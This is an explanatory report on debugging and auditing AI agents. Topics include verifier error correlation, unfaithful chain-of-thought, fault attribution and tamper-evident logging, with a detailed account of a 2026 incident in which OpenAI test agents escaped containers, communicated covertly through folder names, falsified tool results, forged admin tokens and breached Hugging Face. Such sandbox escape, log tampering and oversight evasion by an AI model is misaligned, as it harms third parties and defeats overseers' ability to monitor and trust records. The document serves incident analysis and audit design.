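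The detector gave "blender" a score of 0.57, but the picture has no blender. Suppose that 57% of all the words it scores at 0.57 really are in the picture. Then the detector is calibrated at that score, and "blender" is one of the 43% of words it is expected to get wrong. A developer can criticize the detector's overall accuracy but has no grounds for singling out this output as a bug.

Accuracy figures don't combine the way specifications do. If three parts are each right for their input 90% of the time, all three are right on between 70% and 90% of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The whole system may do better than that if a later part compensates for an earlier one's errors. Kästner and colleagues suggest, for example, that a reranker might learn to penalize captions that mention a person, because the generator often mentions people who aren't in the image. If someone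 then fixed the generator, the reranker would still penalize captions that correctly mention people.

### How much of this applies to language models?

A language model also learned from examples, but an agent's developer can write down much of what each role must do, such as staying within the price limit. Most roles also have vaguer duties, such as choosing a hotel that is "convenient for the meeting", which two experienced travel managers might judge differently. Kästner and colleagues reject a sharp division between ordinary software and learned components, and recommend writing specifications, even partial ones.

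A written duty settles whether an output is wrong. Whether the component is defective is a separate matter, because a planner that ignores the limit once in 500 calls may be as good as any available. Let $r_i$ be the share of outputs at step $i$ that break the step's duty, given the inputs it receives in practice. If a run succeeds whenever every step does its duty, then

$$P(\text{run fails}) \le r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

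Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 0.5% at each of 40 steps. Up to 20% of runs can then fail, whether or not the errors are related, while every component stays within its allowance. The developer can still find the wrong step in each failed run, but it makes little sense to repair one component when the problem is that the design has too many steps, or too few checks, for the error rate it allows.

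Faults like the blender caption arise in agents whose components have vague duties. If the history summary for the traveller who uses a wheelchair mentions only "limited mobility", the planner might pick a hotel with a lift but three steps at the entrance, and the verifier might confirm that there is a lift. The summary wasn't false, the planner followed it, and the verifier checked something sensible. Asking which of them failed leads to an argument about how much information each should have had.

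Agents can have non-monotonic errors too, usually because someone has written a workaround. If a developer notices that the memory tends to return price limits that are 30 euros too high, they may tell the planner to stay 30 euros below whatever limit it receives. The bookings are then correct until, months later, a colleague fixes the memory so that it returns the correct limit of 150 euros. The planner now searches for rooms below 120 euros and finds none. Because the failures begin when the memory is fixed, a developer comparing versions will suspect the memory, even though the fix was correct. The developer can at least read the workaround in the planner's prompt, whereas the caption system's behavior was hidden in learned weights.

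### One model in every role

A common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail for the same underlying reason. In an agent whose roles all use the same model, that reason may be the model. Suppose an employee requests a room for 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the planner books it for 4 March. The verifier, which runs on the same model, misreads the date in the same way and approves the booking. Both errors come from the model's tendency to read dates in the American order, although they can look like two independent faults in the log. A developer who corrects this tendency only in the planner's prompt leaves it in every other role.

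When the planner and verifier use the same model, the verifier can miss more mistakes than it did in tests. Suppose the planner gets 10% of bookings wrong, and the verifier misses 20% of other models' mistakes in tests. The developer expects 2% of bookings to be wrong and undetected. If the verifier misses 70% of the mistakes its own model makes, the true figure is 7%.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers, some of them their own, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis controlled for some verifiers accepting more answers overall and some models writing more plausible mistakes. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the model had written it. A verifier that accepts half of other models' mistakes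 would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

A verifier from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore be less diverse in their errors, although the comparison covers only models available by 2025.

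These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters just as much to someone choosing a verifier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{\text{cases where both are wrong with the same answer}}{\text{cases where at least one is wrong}}$$

If two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 6 of them, at least one model is wrong on 14 questions, so the measure is 6/14, or 43%. It would be zero if they never made the same mistake.

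More recent studies also find that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote scored lower partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. That figure probably overstates their shared faults, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

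An outside reviewer can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from using a more capable model rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song, the sole author, could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

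A verifier also has to be good enough to recognise the planner's mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked mathematical solutions written by all three. Each found errors more easily in the work of Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than in the work of the other two. So using a cheap model as the verifier for variety may result in nearly everything being approved.

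Using the same model to check a plan can work if the verifier has something the planner lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons, such as that the verifier has a narrower job and can compare attempts that disagree. The verifier may also look up a source that no attempt consulted. It still misses an error if it never examines the relevant claim or if no available evidence can settle that claim. In the date example, asking the same model to "check the booking carefully" probably changes little, but a calendar entry for the meeting would expose the mistake whichever model reads it. If the employee picks the date from a calendar, the date is unambiguous for every role.

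A developer who suspects a common cause can rerun the verifier alone on the recorded plan, first with a different model, then with the same model and new evidence. The developer can also test the verifier on the planner's past mistakes, because made-up errors, though easier to collect, may be of a kind that the shared model never makes.

### Inside a single call

Sometimes the developer finds the one faulty call but can't trace the fault any further. The log records the context and the output, but not why that context led to that output. When the planner picks the wrong hotel from a list of 20, the reason may be the order of the list, a word in the instructions or something in the model's training. A developer will naturally look first at the model's written reasoning, if the provider returns it.

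Researchers test such reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

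In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Model size mattered less than model family and training. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

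A developer who logs only final answers loses most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. In Young's results, a simple keyword search found these in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint.

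Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a few paragraphs can't list everything that influenced a model. They tested small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. Replacing some of that reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, so the text had contributed to the answer even without naming the hint. They also sampled the same question repeatedly. One model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts hardly helped when hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks.

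That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help a developer much. The log of a failed run contains only one attempt, not 16, and an incomplete account can hide the cause just as a false one can. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models acting as verifiers had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or invented facts.

*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over the whole reasoning text. Every sentence would then look reasonable, and the influence could not be traced to any one of them. In other cases, the text may not explain the answer because the model had already settled on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on its answer, and found that they often did so early, then went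 on producing what looked like deliberation.

Hint tests are harsh because they use quiz questions that a model could answer without much writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation of travel times in the planner's reasoning therefore deserves more trust than a sentence explaining why it preferred one of two similar hotels. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

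Changing a model's context gives better evidence about the source of an error than reading its explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it about the range.

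Their method has a stronger model propose such edits and test 5 to 15 of them, which costs about one or two dollars per behaviour. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal states, but an investigator using any of these was no better at predicting which edits would matter than one using the transcript alone. Some behaviours, such as the choice of a character's name in a story, change with almost any rewording, and these may have no explanation that a developer could use.

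### Model fault, prompt fault or harness fault?

Once an edit removes a failure, people tend to name the fault after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that invented a file name for a tool call. Its instructions included a rule to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. There are at least three ways to describe this failure:

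| Description | Repair it suggests | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault: the model made up a fact | Train it to report missing information despite formatting rules | The model's provider |
| Prompt fault: the rule ruled out an honest reply | Allow a reply that says what is missing | The author of the prompt |
| Harness fault: nothing checked the file name | Reject calls that name a nonexistent file | The developer of the harness |

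Karvonen and colleagues showed that removing the rule fixes the failure. The other two repairs could plausibly work too, and the descriptions don't contradict each other. A company that rents a hosted model can't retrain it, so its developers will call the failure a prompt fault. The provider can't control its customers' prompts, so it has good reason to record the same run as a model fault.

A failure that disappears when the developer swaps the model may not be the model's fault alone. It may also disappear when they keep the model and change the prompt. In that case, the failure needed both the old model and the old prompt, just as some failures need two mistaken steps. Shapley values would split the blame evenly between the model and the prompt, but that doesn't tell the developer what to change.

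Comparing the repairs on other tasks is more useful than assigning the fault to one component. Removing the "NO other text" rule might fix this case but break a program that accepts only a tool call. A check in the harness would catch invented file names from any model and under any prompt, but not an invented date in the same call. Retraining could help in cases that nobody has anticipated, though it may take months and change other behaviour. A report that uses the label "model fault" or "prompt fault" should also state which repair was tested and on which tasks it worked, because otherwise the label mostly depends on who wrote the report.

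### Causing a failure and being responsible for it

A rerun can show that changing something would have prevented a failure. That makes it a cause, and every failure has many causes. Responsibility also requires a duty that someone or something failed to carry out. The two come apart in the hotel run, where the stored limit was out of date:

| Event or condition | Would a change here have prevented the breach of policy? | Was there a breach of duty? |
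|---|---|---|
| The company lowered its limit from 180 to 150 euros | Yes | No |
| Memory returned 180 euros | Yes | Yes, if memory must return the limit in force |
| The planner chose the room at 170 euros | Yes | No, the room was within the limit it received |
| Nothing compared the price with the policy before payment | Yes | Only if someone had the duty to build such a check |

An experiment can fill in the middle column but not the last one, which depends on what the designers decided and wrote down.

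A component can also fail in its duty without changing the outcome. Suppose memory wrongly returns a limit of 180 euros, the orchestrator doesn't pass any limit on, and the planner books a room at 170. If the developer corrects only the memory, the planner still receives no limit, and if they correct only the orchestrator, the planner receives 180 and may still book the same room. A developer who tests corrections one component at a time would therefore find neither at fault, although both failed. They have to correct both together to see the effect, or find the faults by comparing what each component did with its written duty.

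If no component had a written duty to prevent the fault, the developer can at least write one for the next run. In the wheelchair example, step-free access could become a required field that the summary must include, the planner must satisfy and the verifier must check against the hotel's description. If another traveller who needs step-free access is sent to a hotel with steps, the developer will be able to see in the log where the requirement was lost.

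## What does an outside auditor need from the logs?

A developer debugging an agent usually trusts the log because they know which program wrote it and who can edit it. An outside auditor has to check the log first. Suppose the company with the hotel agent suspects its supplier of hiding overpriced bookings, and the supplier hands over a log in which memory returned a limit of 180 euros. The auditor has to establish that the log is complete, that the agent couldn't write to it, and that nobody has changed it since it was written. The auditor also needs to know which agent made each booking, for whom, and with whose permission.

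An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how hard this is. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they could trust them.

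### The records that investigators had

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two datasets. The first was 1.2 million entries from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages. The agents had used it as a message board by writing text into folder names, and the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

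The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they couldn't rerun most of the agents from a changed step, and their conclusions depend almost entirely on the records.

An accurate log of actions can still support the wrong account of why an agent acted. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of recovering about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attacker had used. The company inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents already believed their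 tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use to them. OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

### Estimating what is missing

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To measure what this selection left out, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

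OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the board's location. The investigators sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote each one. They traced another 6 to an agent but not to a specific action, and they couldn't trace the last one.

They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. They traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, which gives a 95% interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. They traced 93 of the 100 to an action, which gives an interval from 86% to 97%.

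The test worked because Artifactory and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The test can't find activity that left no message on the board, such as files agents exchanged through an outside service. Scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of communication happened elsewhere, but those scans could cover only the agents already in the dataset.

The hotel auditor can run the same kind of test with the company's card statements, which the supplier doesn't control. If the statements contain 412 bookings and the log contains 409, the auditor knows that three are missing and which hotels to ask about them. Numbering the log's entries also helps, because a deleted entry leaves a gap, but numbering doesn't reveal events that were never logged.

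Some gaps in OpenAI's transcripts came from resets of the containers, the isolated environments where the agents ran commands. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. Messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board, and one agent later wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending its own. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. A recorder that immediately copies each entry to separate storage should avoid this loss.

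The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the "date" command, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered the easy parts of the transcripts.

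An auditor needs logs with recorded times from synchronised clocks to establish who did what first. Wijk and colleagues had estimated times, which made this harder. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose announcement spread the technique, but the researchers can't rule out that their estimates are wrong. An auditor checking whether a manager approved a booking before or after the payment may have to separate two events that are seconds apart.

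### Logs within the agent's reach

The agents often edited or deleted log files they found inside their containers, because they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't set up this check. The tampering also had no effect on the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those outside the containers by a different mechanism. Many of the agents suspected this.

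Some agents did get false entries into the real transcripts by breaking out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and interfering with the program that carried out tool calls. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The transcript shows the result "SPOOFTEST" with no pause, because the command never ran. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of the falsified calls were small, obvious tests, and the steps each agent took to set up the deception remained visible in its transcript. The investigators can't rule out subtler cases, and their first automated search for deception missed all of the falsified calls.

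In these cases the recorder correctly stored the result it received, but that result came from a machine the agent controlled. Storing the log outside the agent's reach is therefore not enough. An auditor also needs a record from the other end of the call, such as the payment provider's record of what it charged for the hotel room.

The two published reports are hard to reconcile on whether manipulated tool records reach the logs used for oversight. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they guess that a grading model would have read the same kind of transcript. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use another copy of the record. An auditor who receives one of several copies should ask which one the company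 treats as authoritative and compare the copies.

Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues think such tampering is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and no attempt in the transcripts succeeded. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they can't rule it out.

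### A hash chain of three records

Programmers have a standard way to make later changes to a log detectable. They compute a hash for each record from the record's own content and the hash of the record before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand. A simple substitute is enough to follow the steps. Take only the amount $a_i$ in each record, start with $h_0 = 0$, and let the hash be the remainder after dividing by 997:

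$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + 13a_i) \bmod 997$$

| Record | Amount in euros | Calculation before dividing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory returned the limit | 180 | 13 × 180 = 2,340 | 346 |
| 2. Planner chose a room | 170 | 7 × 346 + 13 × 170 = 4,632 | 644 |
| 3. Booking tool paid | 170 | 7 × 644 + 13 × 170 = 6,718 | 736 |

Suppose someone at the supplier changes 180 to 150 in the first record, so that the planner appears to have ignored a correct limit. The hash of that record should now be 953, but the log still contains 346. If they replace 346 with 953, the second record no longer matches its hash, which should be 905 instead of 644. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later hash, which changes the chain to 953, 905, 569.

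The new chain is consistent, so an auditor who receives only the log can't tell it from the original. But if the supplier sent the auditor the latest hash, 736, on the day of the booking, the auditor can see that the chain now ends in a different number. This protection depends on keeping the latest hash where neither the agent nor the people who run the log can reach it.

| What happened | Is the chain consistent? | Does a separately held 736 reveal it? |
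|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an amount | No | Yes |
| Someone changed an amount and recomputed all later hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deleted record 2 | No | Yes |
| Someone cut off record 3 | Yes, ending in 644 | Yes |
| The agent booked a second room and nothing recorded it | Yes | No |
| The tool reported 170 euros but charged 190 | Yes | No |

With the toy formula, a forger could easily adjust another amount until the chain ended in 736 again, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

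If the company sends out the latest hash only once a day, someone can rewrite or cut off up to a day's entries at the end of the log without leaving a trace. A company that may later have to erase personal data can chain hashes of the messages instead of the messages themselves, so that erasing the text doesn't break the chain.

A hash chain could have settled the doubt about the message board. If OpenAI had regularly stored hashes of the board on a system that the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have checked whether older messages changed on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues also had no earlier hashes of the transcripts, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. A hash chain wouldn't have helped with the 96 falsified transcripts, because the results were already false when the recorder stored them.

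### Which agent, for whom, and with whose permission?

Logs often identify an actor by the credential it used, such as a password or an access token. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so a record of that credential could only narrow an action down to one of those workloads. Wijk and colleagues instead searched the transcripts to find out who wrote each message. The names on the message board were a poor guide because the agents had chosen them. One agent called itself PHASEONE10841 and a later one took a similar name. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

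A valid signature in a log shows that the signer had the key, but the signer may not be the person or agent the key belongs to. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but agents then obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. They later stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to forge an administrator's token, which the service accepted. During its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

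The agents also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Anyone who looked only at account names would have attributed the agents' actions to users who knew nothing about them. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their records by comparing what each had found, although neither had planned for the records to be matched. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same third-company account.

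If an agent follows its instructions, the developer can make its requests to other companies traceable by giving it its own credential and including an identifier for the run and the organisation responsible in each request. An agent trying to avoid controls may leave the identifier out or use someone else's, so the receiving company still needs its own records.

Permission is harder to establish than identity, because the record may contain an approval from someone who had no right to give it. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with an innocent-sounding description. An AI model reviewing the case for the investigators suggested it might be less worrying than it looked, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change, but those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

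In the hotel example, the auditor can check each part of the authorisation against a source outside the agent:

| What the auditor must establish | Entry for the booking | Source for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Run 2291, using its own credential | Records of whoever issued the credential |
| Person | The employee who asked for the room | The company's sign-in records |
| Permission | Travel policy in force, limit 150 euros; no exception | Policy archive and the manager's approvals |

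The last row matters most here. The room cost 170 euros, so the booking needed an exception, dated before the payment, from a manager authorized to grant one. A log that only records "approved" doesn't show that a manager granted the exception, because the agent's verifier may have written that word after comparing the price with the outdated limit of 180 euros.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

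The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An agent that books hotels for staff would probably not count as one. Three articles set out the main duties:

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
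| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control, and monitor how the system operates |

Article 12 requires the recorded events to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Authorities can ask providers for access to the logs.

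These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

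Six months of logs would have been enough for the Hugging Face investigation, because the first known file that agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April 2026, exactly three months before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Six months may be too short for an agent with a long memory, such as a recruitment agent that uses a wrong fact about an applicant eight months after storing it.

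The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether a log must contain what the model received and returned. Article 12 describes the purposes of logging but doesn't mention prompts, contexts or outputs. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For these, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

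For other high-risk systems, the text doesn't settle whether a list of events with times and outcomes is enough. A provider could argue that it is, but an authority could reply that nobody can recognise a risky situation in a recruitment agent's log without the application the agent was reading. The authority's argument seems stronger for agents, because nobody can judge a component by its own input if the log leaves out contexts. But companies also have to limit how much personal data they collect.

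The limitation to logs "under their control" matters for agents too, because an agent's records are often spread over several companies. The model's provider may have the full context, the deployer may have only the final decision, and the owner of a tool may have the only reliable record of what the tool did. In the Hugging Face case, the logs that revealed the 17,600 actions were on a sandbox that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require a hash chain or a copy outside the company, although Article 15 of the Act has a general cybersecurity requirement.

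These rules would probably not have covered the July agents even if the duties had already applied. The agents were running an internal test, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a system on the market or into service.

### Standards that are nearly finished

Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. ISO says companies should use it with a risk management system.

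Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the document had just become a final draft. Later that month, ISO listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, which would have meant publication by August at the latest. But in September a European catalogue of technology standards still listed a final draft in its entry from StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, so either the work took longer or the catalogue was out of date. Europe has to adopt the standard separately, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the expected date.

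A second standard, EN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. European standards bodies intend it to become a harmonised standard, which would let companies that follow it presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. In June it was still a draft open for comment. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. The draft also covers logging for monitoring by both providers and deployers, and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help.

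The draft also has companies use risk management to identify which events to log. If that remains in the final version, two companies with similar agents could both follow the standard even if only one of them records the model's inputs. An auditor would then need the company's risk analysis as well as its log to tell whether an event is missing because it didn't happen or because the company chose not to record it.

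### Holding a log and examining it

OpenAI had evidence of its agents' behaviour long before the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | Staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop |
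| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken over Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the events on the earlier dates as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The most instructive case is 27 June, when a tool searched the log and people read the result and understood roughly what the agents were doing, but let the run continue. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered,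 although other employees had seen it weeks earlier.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate knowing what to look for, and the report doesn't give the number of false alarms the system raises. A faster alert also wouldn't have changed the decision of 27 June. Another of OpenAI's new rules addresses that problem more directly, because teams that receive an alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

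Hugging Face also had to improve its response. Its anomaly detection first revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In another case that summer, the delay was much longer. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It isn't clear from the dates alone whether OpenAI had an unread record of the access from the start. Either way, the government depended on the company to find the access and report it.

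Outside investigators have the opposite problem: they want to read the log but may be unable to get through it. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the twelve kinds of behaviour they searched for, including attempts to evade security checks.

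Using this model also created a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have misled them on purpose and that they might not have noticed, though they found no specific case of this. Using a model from another company for part of the analysis would have reduced the risk, but it would have meant sending confidential transcripts outside OpenAI.

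OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of its own systems and the quality of its response, so it is the only source for the account of the warnings it missed. It could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that their report discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI's openness, and admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators.

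A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was not satisfied with these terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies don't offer it voluntarily.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to also establish whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Investigators would need training records as well as the logs of the failed runs, so a company that wants to allow such an investigation has to keep both.
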